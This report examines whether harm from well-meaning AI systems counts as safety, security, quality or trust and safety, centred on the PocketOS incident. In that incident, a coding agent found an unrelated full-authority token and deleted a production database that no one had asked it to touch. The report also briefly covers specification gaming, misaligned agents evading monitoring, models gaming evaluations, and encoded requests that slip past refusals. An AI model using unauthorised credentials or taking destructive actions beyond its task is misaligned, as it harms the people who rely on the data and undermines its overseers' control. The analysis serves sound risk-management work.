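# Harm from well-meaning AI systems: safety, security, quality, or trust and safety?

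## Harm without an attacker, and the words used for it

In this report, *benign-intent harm* means harm that an AI system causes when nobody has compromised it and no user, developer or outsider meant harm. For example, a coding assistant might wipe a company's records while making a small repair, or a chatbot might give bad medical advice to someone who trusts it.

People who work on AI disagree about whether harm from well-meaning AI systems is a matter of AI safety, AI security, ordinary product quality, or trust and safety, the department that polices content and conduct on a company's products. The choice affects which team acts when something breaks, which methods it uses, and whether anyone records the event.

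### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a small software company called PocketOS lost its live production database. Rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use its software to run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

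An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending mail or changing records. PocketOS was using the agent in Cursor, an AI coding tool. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud platform, hosted the database.

The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch: a login detail didn't match what the system expected. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume (roughly, a virtual disk) on Railway. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that programs use as a password. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave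 full authority over Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the volume was gone, along with the production data stored on it.

The API did not require confirmation. Abdelwahab concedes in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that a person who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request through the API did not. According to Crane, the volume-level backups were stored on the same volume and were deleted with it. He restored from the newest copy he could access, which was three months old. He spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, while drivers were arriving to pick up cars that the firms had no record of.

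Crane and Railway give different accounts of whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that already existed, but admits that the process for creating one didn't make clear which to pick. Either way, this token could do far more than its job required, which breaks the old security rule of *least privilege*, that a person or program should have only the access its task needs.

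Other accounts disagree on dates and, more seriously, on how much data came back. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives 24 April, which fits Crane's "Friday afternoon". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* for ABC News, calls Sunday the day after the incident, probably counting from Crane's Saturday post. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, gives a 30-hour outage. That looks like a misreading, because thirty hours is roughly how long Crane had been waiting for an answer from Railway when he wrote his post. By then his customers were working again on the old backup, with large gaps. The missing records took about two days to return, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

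Sources disagree on whether PocketOS recovered all its data. Techzine reports that the company could not fully recover the past few months of data, and the OECD entry reports significant data loss. But the Techzine article doesn't mention Railway's rescue and seems to retell Crane's first post, which he wrote while the data were still missing. Crane later announced the recovery, and Leib quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data back within 30 minutes of stepping in. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data were restored "apparently in full". PC Gamer says that Railway recovered "a more recent backup", so a small amount of data added between that backup and the deletion could still be missing. The loss was therefore mostly temporary, but the claim that all the data came back rests on Railway's word.

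PocketOS is the running example because both the victim and the infrastructure company have published detailed accounts, and neither claims there was an attack. Other reports describe similar incidents. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian security-news report from July 2026, describes how a later model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season.

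### Whose intent?

The claim that nobody meant harm covers the user, the developer, any outsider, and perhaps the system itself, and each needs to be considered separately. Crane's company wanted a staging task done. Cursor, Anthropic and Railway had nothing to gain from a customer losing its database, and no account of the case mentions an outsider steering the agent. The case therefore meets the definition above, which concerns only people.

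The definition leaves the system's own intent open because people who agree on all the facts still disagree about it. Cooper told ABC News that the culprit was a "rogue customer AI". Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, took the opposite view in a comment collected in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026). He said the agent "didn't go rogue. It guessed wrong with root access", which is unrestricted control of a system.

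Crane thought he had better evidence than either, because he had asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing, and had violated its standing rules. Crane called this a confession, but it's weak evidence about causes. A language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation, which may not match what produced the command. The command, the token and the missing confirmation step are all on record independently of the agent's reply.

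Two neighbouring categories can look identical from the outside. *Misuse* means that a person deliberately directs a system towards harm. *Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, so that the model follows them. In a filing of 9 March to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had asked for comments on the security of agents, Anthropic (2026) describes how an attacker plants text in a web page, a document or a tool's output. The user never sees this text, and the agent cannot reliably distinguish it from legitimate content.

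If a resentful employee had told the agent to delete the PocketOS volume, or a stranger had planted a line in a shared document telling any agent that read it to do so, Railway's servers would have received the same command with the same token, and the same data would have been lost. Only the events before the command would have been different. In the real case, the agent was *uncompromised*, meaning that no attacker had altered, poisoned or hijacked it.

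It is sometimes hard to tell whether an attacker was involved. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and Anthropic points out that an agent can save a mistaken inference and treat it as settled from then on. An attacker can also plant the same false note. If the agent acts on the note weeks later, the failure is the same in both cases, and an investigator who finds only the note may never learn whether an attacker was responsible.

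### Four kinds of harm

In the simplest case, an agent misreads an instruction. Anthropic's filing gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user wants to delete only that person's emails from last month, but the agent deletes every email in either group. Suppose 400 emails arrived last month and the person has sent 150 in all, 20 of them last month. The user expects to lose 20 emails but loses 400 + 150 − 20 = 530.

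Anthropic says that such cases are not user errors, but this example is less clear-cut than that, because the agent followed the instruction on an ordinary reading. The better criticism seems to be that the order was ambiguous and the deletion large enough that the agent should have asked first. A careful human assistant probably would have asked before deleting 530 emails.

An agent can also reach a user's legitimate goal by a route the user never meant to allow. In Anthropic's second example, an agent without email access needs to get a message to someone and does so by editing the description of a one-on-one calendar invitation. In the third, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it was permitted to read. Anthropic notes that the ability to find routes nobody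 spelled out is also what makes an agent useful, and that whether a given route is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent can't see.

A closely related term is *specification gaming*, which means meeting the literal requirements of a task in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to make a program pass all its tests might delete the tests. The calendar agent didn't game its specification, because it delivered the message the user wanted delivered.

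PocketOS belongs mostly with the unauthorised routes, though it fits Anthropic's description imperfectly. Anthropic describes an agent that stays inside its *granted* permissions, but Crane never granted this agent the domain token. The agent found the token in a file, and Railway's API accepted it because the API checks tokens and cannot check what their owners intended. The agent was within its permissions in the technical sense that the system let it through, but not in any sense Crane would recognise.

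The PocketOS command also contained two separate faults, which research on computer-use agents (agents that operate a computer much as a person would) helps to distinguish. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses "unintended behavior" only for goal-directed action towards a harmful outcome that departs from what the user wanted, when the instructions and environment are harmless and there is no adversary. In a "general mistake", the agent understands the user correctly but makes an error in carrying out the task, such as acting on the wrong item on the screen. Deleting a volume that nobody had asked it to delete looks like unintended behaviour, while
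deleting it from production instead of staging looks like a general mistake. If the agent had deleted a staging volume as it intended, Crane would have lost some test data and probably never written a post.

Erratic behaviour is a third kind. *Reliability* means how consistently and predictably a system does its task, as distinct from how well it does on average. Suppose two agents each succeed at 95 per cent of database jobs. One always fails on the same awkward type of job, so its owner learns to do those by hand, while the other fails with no pattern, so its owner can't plan around the failures. Telling which sort of agent was involved in an incident takes repeated runs of the same task, and nobody has published such runs for the PocketOS case.

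The last kind of harm needs no tools or permissions. The system only produces text, and a person then acts, or fails to act, because of it. For example, a chatbot might tell a man with chest pain to lie down and see how he feels in the morning, or agree night after night with a lonely user's increasingly strange beliefs. Ideas that engineers developed with databases in mind don't fit conversational harm well, because there is no deletion to undo and often no single moment when the conversation went wrong.

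### Misalignment, the disputed edge

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts AI risks by their causes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a broad range of mental work. The paper focuses on harms large enough to significantly hurt humanity. Losing a car-rental database is far less serious, but the same categories apply to harm of any size.

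DeepMind divides AI risks into four areas. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system takes actions that it *knows* the developer did not intend. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without knowing it will. DeepMind's example is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

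Benign-intent harm excludes misuse by definition and clearly includes mistakes. Structural risks often involve no ill will either, but no particular system has failed, so there is no failure to assign to a team.

Misalignment generally means that a system pursues goals its developer or user did not intend. DeepMind's definition adds that the system does so knowingly, which makes the AI the adversary, whereas in misuse the adversary is the user. Whether a misaligned agent does harm "without an attacker" therefore depends on whether a program can be an attacker. If it can, the attacker is inside the system, and it makes sense to defend against it as one would against an intruder. DeepMind does propose something like this. Besides training models to behave well, it wants monitoring and access control that would limit the damage even if the training failed. The question has become less theoretical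 since AI companies' own agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

The line between misalignment and mistake is hard to apply to the PocketOS agent. Crane's project had explicit safety rules and nobody had requested a deletion, which suggests the agent acted against its instructions and points towards misalignment. But the rule it quoted afterwards forbids destructive *git* commands (git is the tool programmers use to track versions of their code). Deleting a cloud volume isn't one of those, so it breaks only the spirit of the rule. And if the agent really believed the volume was confined to staging, it didn't know what it was destroying, which points towards a mistake. DeepMind's criterion depends on what the system knew, and the only evidence of that is a paragraph the agent wrote after the fact.

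### The four labels

Within a week of the deletion, people from security companies were classifying it in contradictory ways. In Alger's collection, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls it "an access control failure". Nicole Carignan of Darktrace says such cases are neither a breakdown in access control nor a security failure in the traditional sense, and blames guardrails that the agent could ignore. John Gallagher of Viakoo calls it a failure of governance. The databases don't resolve the disagreement. The OECD entry is tagged both "Safety" and "Robustness & digital security", while an automatic classifier at the AI Incident Database labeled the incident "Lack of capability or robustness" and marked the intent as unintentional.

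Four labels have serious claims.

AI safety, in the narrow sense, means preventing unintended harm by AI systems; the broad sense also includes preventing deliberate misuse. Its natural tool is *hazard analysis*, a safety-engineering method in which analysts start from possible losses and identify the actions or conditions that could cause them, with or without an attacker.

AI security means protecting AI systems, and what they can reach, from loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Practitioners usually begin with a *threat model*, a structured account of what needs protection, from whom or what, and how the harm could happen.

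Those three properties come from information security. Confidentiality means that data stay secret, integrity means that they stay correct, and availability means that they stay usable. The PocketOS deletion destroyed availability at once. Integrity suffered after the restore from the old backup, because newer customers were missing from PocketOS's own database while the payment system still had them and kept billing them. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that anyone's data leaked. Part of the dispute is whether such a loss counts as a *security* matter when no adversary caused it. But security teams already have the concept of *insider risk*, which covers deliberate or accidental harm from someone or something with legitimate access.

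From a product quality perspective, the harm is a defect, meaning the product failed to do what its maker offered and its buyer reasonably expected. Makers would measure reliability and use the usual engineering remedies for a faulty product, such as testing, fixes and recalls.

Trust and safety is the company function that writes and enforces rules on content and conduct to protect a product's users. It developed to deal with what people post and do to one another online. Of the harms that AI systems cause without anyone intending them, harm to a vulnerable user in a chatbot conversation is the closest to that work.

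## The case for calling it safety

A simple way to sort AI harms is by intent, treating unintended harm as a safety issue and deliberate harm as a security issue. Rescorla (2026) uses this split in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* and calls it "conventional (but not universal)". For him, safety issues are the cases in which no party is malicious.

### Two definitions and a message

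Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), three computer scientists at Ohio State University, have worked out this view in the most detail. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, they define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid harming people, institutions or its surroundings when nobody intends harm, even if its inputs, goals, training data or operating conditions are uncertain. They define AI security as its ability to stay "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability when adversaries are present. A security problem in their sense requires an asset worth protecting, a vulnerability, and an adversary who exploits it, so harm without an adversary is not a security problem, however severe it is.

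They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends Bob over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Suppose the rule is to add up the digits and keep the last digit of the sum. Alice sends 472 with the checksum 3, because 4 + 7 + 2 = 13. If noise turns the 7 into a 1, Bob receives 412 and computes 7, which doesn't match Alice's 3, so he knows that something went wrong.

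Suppose Eve wants Bob to read 412. She changes the digit and replaces the checksum with 7, and Bob's check passes. Real checksums use much better rules, but Eve can still beat them because the rules are public and she can run them too. So Alice uses a message authentication code, a tag she computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve can still alter the message, but she can't produce a matching tag without the key.

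The keyed tag also detects noise. A message that changes by chance will almost never match its old tag (with a good 32-bit tag, about once in four billion tries). Lin and colleagues don't say this explicitly, and it's a bit awkward for their argument, since it suggests that the security tool makes the safety tool redundant. But their tools for accidents also include error-correcting codes, which let Bob reconstruct the original message, while the authentication code only lets him detect the change and discard the message. The authentication code also requires Alice and Bob to share and protect a key, which is unnecessary work if noise is the only threat.

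A more serious limit of the analogy is that Alice always writes the message she means to send, and the trouble starts afterwards. At PocketOS, the agent itself composed a bad command. The delete command then reached Railway intact and with a valid token, so neither kind of check would have stopped it. The analogy shows that accidents and attacks can call for different tools, but it doesn't show which tool would have helped Crane.

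### Accidents, vases and aircraft

The idea that AI safety is about accidents owes a lot to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). They define an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but have no practical way to check it often. The objective may also be right but the system learns badly, from poor data or reckless trial and error. They list security (what an adversary can do to a system) and abuse (using a system to harm other people) among related problems that the paper leaves to others.

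"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives an example that fits PocketOS surprisingly well, though it was written ten years earlier. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else the robot might break. The designer really wanted the robot to move the box "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Similarly, Crane's agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch, and it deleted a storage volume that his rules hadn't listed.

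Amodei and colleagues also suggest keeping an agent out of positions where it could easily do damage. For example, they would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. Letting an agent read a file that contains a token with unlimited permissions creates much the same risk.

Older industries also separated safety from security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes how aviation safety covers standards for aircraft and procedures for flying them, while aviation security covers passenger screening, cockpit doors and armed officers on board. Nuclear negotiators treated accidents and malicious acts separately, and the rules on sharing information came to differ. The United States often found it easier to give other countries its safety techniques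 than its security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose weak points in its own systems. This is a reason to classify AI accidents under safety, since others can learn more from an accident if its details aren't secret.

The nuclear history also shows that the split between safety and security is a convention. Chinese uses one word for both (*anquan*), as does Russian (*bezopasnost*), so negotiators had to specify which one they meant. The International Atomic Energy Agency has recently suggested that its safety and security communities would benefit from working together more.

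### The broad and narrow senses

Much of the confusion comes from people using "safety" in both a narrow and a broad sense. Qi and colleagues point out that Amodei's group kept security outside AI safety, while Dan Hendrycks and colleagues later included many security problems in it. They also note that the security writer Joseph Thacker made safety a part of security. Funders have also had to choose what safety covers. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on defending such systems against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that work under a separate programme.

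Qi and colleagues worry that people who use the term "AI safety" differently will misunderstand each other. If academics call for "AI safety" regulation and assume the term includes security, lawmakers used to the narrower meaning may write rules that leave security out.

Unlike Lin and colleagues, Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security mainly by the direction of the harm. Safety is about what a system does to the world around it, and security is about protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Both tests put PocketOS under safety, but they give different results when a criminal gets a chatbot to write malware. Lin and colleagues call that a security matter because the criminal means harm. Qi and colleagues consider it first of all a safety matter because the harm falls on the outside world, although stopping the criminal from getting around the chatbot's refusals takes security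 work.

The best-known example of the broad sense is the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help produce. Lin and colleagues quote its 2025 edition, which counted preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still define safety broadly, as being unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and keep "security" for resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks. They narrowed the report's scope by topic, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

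Their glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. PocketOS therefore falls under safety in the broad sense too, which is enough for a reader who only needs to classify it.

The choice of sense matters more for money and attention. Of the eight sections on risks in the 2026 report, four deal with malicious use and one with unreliable systems. Counting sections is a crude measure, and there are good reasons to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons. But a company could fund "AI safety" in this broad sense for years without paying anyone to think about agents that delete databases. People who want the label so that accidents get proper attention therefore need the narrow sense.

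### What a security team might leave undone

The best argument for the safety label is that accidents need their own methods, budget and expertise, which a security team won't supply.

Qi and colleagues explain that the methods differ because accidental failures are fairly stable, while attackers change their approach when a defence appears. With enough data, engineers can estimate how often each kind of accident happens and bring the average down, though rare surprises remain. For attackers, past frequencies are a poor guide to what they will do next. In mathematical terms, accident work minimises the *expected* loss over the situations a system is likely to meet, while security work minimises the *maximum* loss that an adversary could force.

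Suppose that a company's staff and agents would accidentally delete 100 important files a year, and that a simple warning prevents 90 of those deletions but any determined attacker can get past it. Someone who works on accidents would consider this an excellent measure. A security reviewer may see almost no value in it, because in security research a single successful bypass does much to discredit a defence. Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation with a strong security bias might neglect this kind of simple protection.

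The two goals can also conflict. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand inputs designed to fool it, tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a security team could succeed by its own standards and leave the company with more accidents.

Expertise in ordinary software engineering helps a company prevent AI accidents, but it is not enough. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that software safety methods rely on a control structure that people programmed explicitly. An AI model acquires its control structure through training and stores it in numerical weights that nobody can simply read. Preventing its accidents takes people who understand how such models learn and generalise, and a typical security department has no particular reason to hire them.

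The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for its last step, that security teams would neglect accidents. The neglect that Qi and colleagues document is of security, in work focused on safety. In one of Meta's 2023 reports on its Llama models, they found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of which concerned attacks on AI. US regulators already had a risk-management regime for the safety of medical devices, yet they had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on it in 2022. These cases suggest that work tends to go undone when nobody names it, which supports giving accidents a name and a budget. But Qi and colleagues offer no example of a security team that neglected accidents.

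### Three objections

When an AI agent deletes a database, nobody knows at first whether someone intended it, because a hijacked agent can leave the same record as a well-meaning one. If intent decides which team is responsible, the company can't assign the incident until the investigation is over.

Defenders of the intent criterion can answer that nobody needs the label in the first hour of an incident, because restoring data and revoking a token are sensible whatever the cause. The label matters earlier, when a company decides what to test and whom to hire, and later, when it works out what to change. One version of the criterion also avoids having to establish motive. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, map the steps from training data to a model's output and ask whether an attacker corrupted any of them. If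 not, the problem counts as safety. Tampering is easier to establish than motive, but it doesn't always leave a trace. When nobody can find out who wrote a false note in an agent's memory, the case stays unclassified, so the answer works well for planning but less well for investigations.

Misaligned models are a harder problem for this view. A model that knowingly works against its developer's wishes looks like an adversary, yet no person intended the harm. There is still a fair amount of agreement on the label. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, and the adversaries they name are hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders. Villa and colleagues define security as concerning malicious actors "other than the model itself". Bengio and colleagues list loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, as a kind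 of malfunction. Because the criterion is what *people* intended, a misaligned model is a safety problem by definition.

That settles which label to use, but it weakens the argument about methods. Counting failures and reducing their average rate works if failures are roughly random. But a model looking for a way around an obstacle may find the rare gap, just as an attacker would. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it's being tested, its failure rate in tests is a poor guide to its failure rate in real use. A safety team that takes responsibility for misalignment will have to plan for the worst case, as security teams do.

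The same weakness can cause both accidents and attacks, so it's also fair to ask why anyone should separate them. The token that the PocketOS agent found would have been just as useful to a thief. Rescorla traces both accidents and attacks to the unpredictability of AI models. In an example from Villa and colleagues, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, mostly using plain text in English and a few other common languages. The model may also understand rarer languages or Base64, which encodes data as ordinary characters, but it may not refuse harmful requests written in them. An attacker can exploit this gap by encoding a request, and someone who speaks a rarer language could presumably run into it by accident.

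The reply is that the same weakness can deserve a different priority depending on whether the concern is accidents or attacks. Qi and colleagues imagine a failure that happens by accident one time in a million, but that an attacker who controls the route can trigger every time. If a company's agents carry out three million tasks a year, it should expect about three such accidents, and whether that's urgent depends on how bad each one is. A team working on accidents and a team working on attacks could therefore rank the problem very differently and both be right about their own part of it. This is a good reason to analyse accidents and attacks separately, but a much weaker reason to separate the repairs, because narrowing the token's permissions would have helped against both the agent and the thief.

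### PocketOS and a harder case

The PocketOS incident fits Lin and colleagues' definition of safety almost word for word. The harm fell on institutions, nobody intended it, and the uncertainty was about the agent's working conditions, specifically whether the volume belonged only to staging. Nobody attacked the agent's data, algorithms or operations. Rescorla also classifies a similar case as safety, in which an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment.

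He also gives a reason for treating such cases together with bad chatbot replies. A language model acts by producing text, which the surrounding software turns into a command. An unwanted deletion and dangerous medical advice are therefore both wrong outputs, one received by a program and the other by a person. An advantage of the safety label is that it covers both the lost database and the man with chest pain without changing what the word usually means.

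Amodei and colleagues' account is less helpful about what to fix, because it looks for the fault in the design of the learning system. At PocketOS, the missing confirmation step and the placement of the backups also mattered. A safety team of only machine-learning researchers might have studied the agent's reasoning and never looked at the backups. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) addresses this kind of weakness by matching three of the 2016 problems to real cases and examining what the technical categories leave out.

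A user who argues with a refusal is a harder case. Rescorla notes that AI systems sometimes turn down harmless requests, which gives people a reason to try again with more pressure, such as by claiming they'll lose their job. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to clear old files from a shared drive. The agent refuses, the worker invents an urgent deadline, and the agent then deletes files that colleagues still need. The worker meant to get past the refusal, though not to harm anyone.

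Rescorla reserves "safety" for cases where people use a system more or less as intended and aren't trying to subvert its controls, but he admits that the line blurs when users don't know the limits. Qi and colleagues see a similar grey area when people feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. They mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose public failure in 2016 began that way.

The sensible answer seems to depend on what the worker knew. If he took the refusal for a glitch, this is an accident and belongs with safety. If he knew that the agent was enforcing a rule and lied to get around it, he defeated a control, and the security team has a reasonable claim to the case even though he only wanted a tidy drive. But this divides cases by whether people respected the controls instead of whether they meant harm, so security ends up with some of the harm that nobody wanted.

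## The case for calling it security

People who prefer the security label usually classify harm by what it damages and ignore motive. They call an event a security matter if data stopped being secret, correct or usable, whoever or whatever caused it. The deletion of PocketOS's database qualifies, regardless of what the agent believed at the time.

### NIST's request for advice

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, took this view in January 2026 when it asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets aside the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in how a system checks logins. It focuses on risks that come from having an AI model inside the system, which it sorts into three categories.

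The first is attacks through data, in which an attacker can poison the data a model learns from or plant instructions in what it reads later. The second is backdoors, hidden triggers that somebody builds into a model to make it misbehave. The third is what NIST calls "uncompromised models", which nobody has attacked or altered but which can still damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data.

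NIST's examples of harm from uncompromised models are specification gaming and the pursuit of misaligned objectives. Its wording also covers plain mistakes, though it doesn't mention them. At PocketOS, a model that nobody had tampered with made the company's data unavailable. Four days after publishing that wording, NIST described the same risk more simply in its announcement *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, which says that models "may take actions that harm security even in the absence of adversarial inputs". That only makes sense if security is a condition of a system that an accident can end as well as an attack.

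CAISI limited the request to agents that make lasting changes outside themselves. It left out ordinary chatbots and people who misuse agents to carry out cyberattacks. The request covered an agent that deletes a rental firm's records by mistake, but not a criminal who uses an agent to break into them. Lin and colleagues, who classify by intent, would call the mistaken deletion safety and the break-in security. NIST has separate guidance on misuse, so the exclusion doesn't mean NIST denies that misuse is a security problem.

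NIST published a request for comments, not a standard, and it didn't claim that accidents involving AI agents belong to security alone. The laws it cites as authority for the request also mention AI safety and "product quality".

NIST received more than 80 substantive comments. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute digest of the comments, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) report that the most common position was to extend NIST's existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new regime. In NIST's own account, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) similarly found wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Their abstract doesn't mention uncompromised models, but it doesn't name any particular kind of attack either.

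### Errors, faults and power cuts

Security specialists treated accidents as security risks long before anyone deployed AI agents. NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a reference for US federal agencies, defines information security risks as those that arise from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The guide lists four types of threat source. Adversarial sources are people, groups or states that mean harm, including malicious insiders. Accidental sources are users and administrators who make mistakes in their everyday work. Structural sources are failures of equipment or software, for example from age or exhausted resources. Environmental sources are fires, floods, power cuts and other events outside the organisation's control.

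A NIST example helps explain why all four belong in one list. A provisioning server (a machine that sets up accounts or other machines) can go offline because an attacker floods it with traffic, a malicious administrator sabotages it, an honest administrator makes an error, a part breaks or the power fails. In every case, the people who need the server can't use it.

According to Lin and colleagues, a security problem needs an asset, a vulnerability and an adversary. NIST's model is similar, but instead of an adversary it has a threat source, which can be "a situation and method that may accidentally exploit a vulnerability". At PocketOS, the asset was the database, and the vulnerabilities were a token with unlimited authority and an API that required no confirmation. The situation was that an agent had a login problem and guessed wrong about what it was deleting.

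An AI agent doesn't fit any of NIST's four types exactly. Accidental sources are "individuals", which an agent isn't. Structural sources include software that fails in conditions beyond its expected limits, but at PocketOS the software ran normally and carried out a bad decision. The closest match is probably the administrator who makes a mistake. The choice of type doesn't matter much, because NIST rates all non-adversarial sources by their range of effects, from minimal to sweeping. PocketOS would score high because its production data and newest backups were on the same volume.

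The guide also weakens the argument that accidents need a separate department because they need different methods. Like Qi and colleagues, NIST distinguishes between predicting accidents and predicting attacks. Assessors using the guide judge the likelihood of an attack from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, and the likelihood of an accident from historical evidence and other data. But they include both estimates in the same assessment.

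For each source, assessors estimate how likely the event is and how likely it is to do damage if it happens, then combine the two. Suppose a company estimates a 2 per cent chance that a thief will use an over-powerful token to delete its database this year, and a 10 per cent chance that one of its own agents will. Its backups are poor, so 90 per cent of such deletions would do lasting damage. The risk of lasting damage is then 1.8 per cent from thieves and 9 per cent from agents, or nearly 11 per cent in total. A team that counted only thieves would report about a sixth of the risk, and might decide that narrowing the token's permissions wasn't worth the effort.

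The estimate for agents is the weak point in this calculation. A company's records of its administrators' mistakes may stay useful for years, but companies change AI models often, and a new model may make different mistakes.

Someone who thinks security is only about attackers can also quote this guide. Its glossary defines "cyber security" as the ability to protect or defend the use of cyberspace "from cyber attacks", and an attack as malicious activity. Read strictly, NIST's *cyber security* therefore excludes the accidents that its *information security* includes. Many people use the two terms interchangeably, which may explain some of the disagreement.

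### Rogue actions

Google includes accidents in its security guidance for agents. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) identify two main risks, the disclosure of sensitive data and "rogue actions", meaning agent behaviour that is unintended, harmful or against policy. They describe prompt injection as a key cause of rogue actions but add that these can also happen without malicious input. For example, an agent asked to email Mike about a project might choose the wrong Mike and send him confidential plans. An agent might also misread the buttons on a complicated website and buy something by accident.

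An agent can take what Google calls a "rogue action" without "going rogue" in the ordinary sense. The term therefore fits the PocketOS deletion whether the agent was out of control or only guessed wrong.

Google's *Risks*, a list that accompanies its Secure AI Framework, covers unintended actions "whether accidental or malicious" and has the same controls for both: limits on the agent's permissions, user control over its actions, and checks on its output. Google adds that an agent with more functions or freedom than it needs increases the risk and the possible damage in both cases. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that companies that wrote to NIST also cited a list of agent risks from OWASP, a group that ranks software weaknesses.

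Google's test is broader than NIST's. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire, defines a rogue action as an operation "not aligned with the user's intent". An accidental purchase meets that test even though all the data involved stay secret, correct and usable. The deletion of 530 emails in Anthropic's example meets both tests, because the user lost access to 510 emails they wanted to keep.

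Other companies classify the same behaviour differently. *Misaligned actions risk for AI*, an entry in IBM's catalogue of AI risks, covers agents whose actions conflict with human values or guidelines, for example because they apply learned goals badly in a new situation. IBM lists it under "Value alignment", a term much closer to the vocabulary of AI safety.

### The agent as an insider

Security teams also deal with people who are authorized to use a company's systems. Keeping outsiders out doesn't help when an employee sends a customer list to the wrong address. Companies therefore limit what employees can access, record what they do and prepare for mistakes. An AI agent also has a login, works inside the company's systems and makes mistakes. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Ericsson, the telecoms company, described agents as "new insiders" in its filing.

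Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, Mallah (2026) warns in *NIST RFI Response* of a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that uses legitimate access to pursue misaligned goals. Colleagues might notice a human insider behaving strangely, but an agent has no social life for them to observe. It can also collect data and credentials gradually, in steps that each look acceptable. Mallah thinks the abilities that help an agent find its way around a complex organisation could also help it avoid monitoring.

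The PocketOS agent seems to have carelessly used a credential it found, one that gave it broad access, rather than schemed to cause harm. Part of Mallah's argument also applies to careless agents. Companies often give an agent more access than its work requires because it's convenient, and he calls this "a structural security failure regardless of intent".

A security team would also recognise what the agent did before the deletion. It lacked the access it needed, so it searched for a credential and used one that nobody had given it. Díaz and colleagues write that agents must not be able to extend their own privileges beyond what somebody has explicitly authorised in advance. If a human contractor had done this, the company's security staff would have wanted to know, even if he was trying to help.

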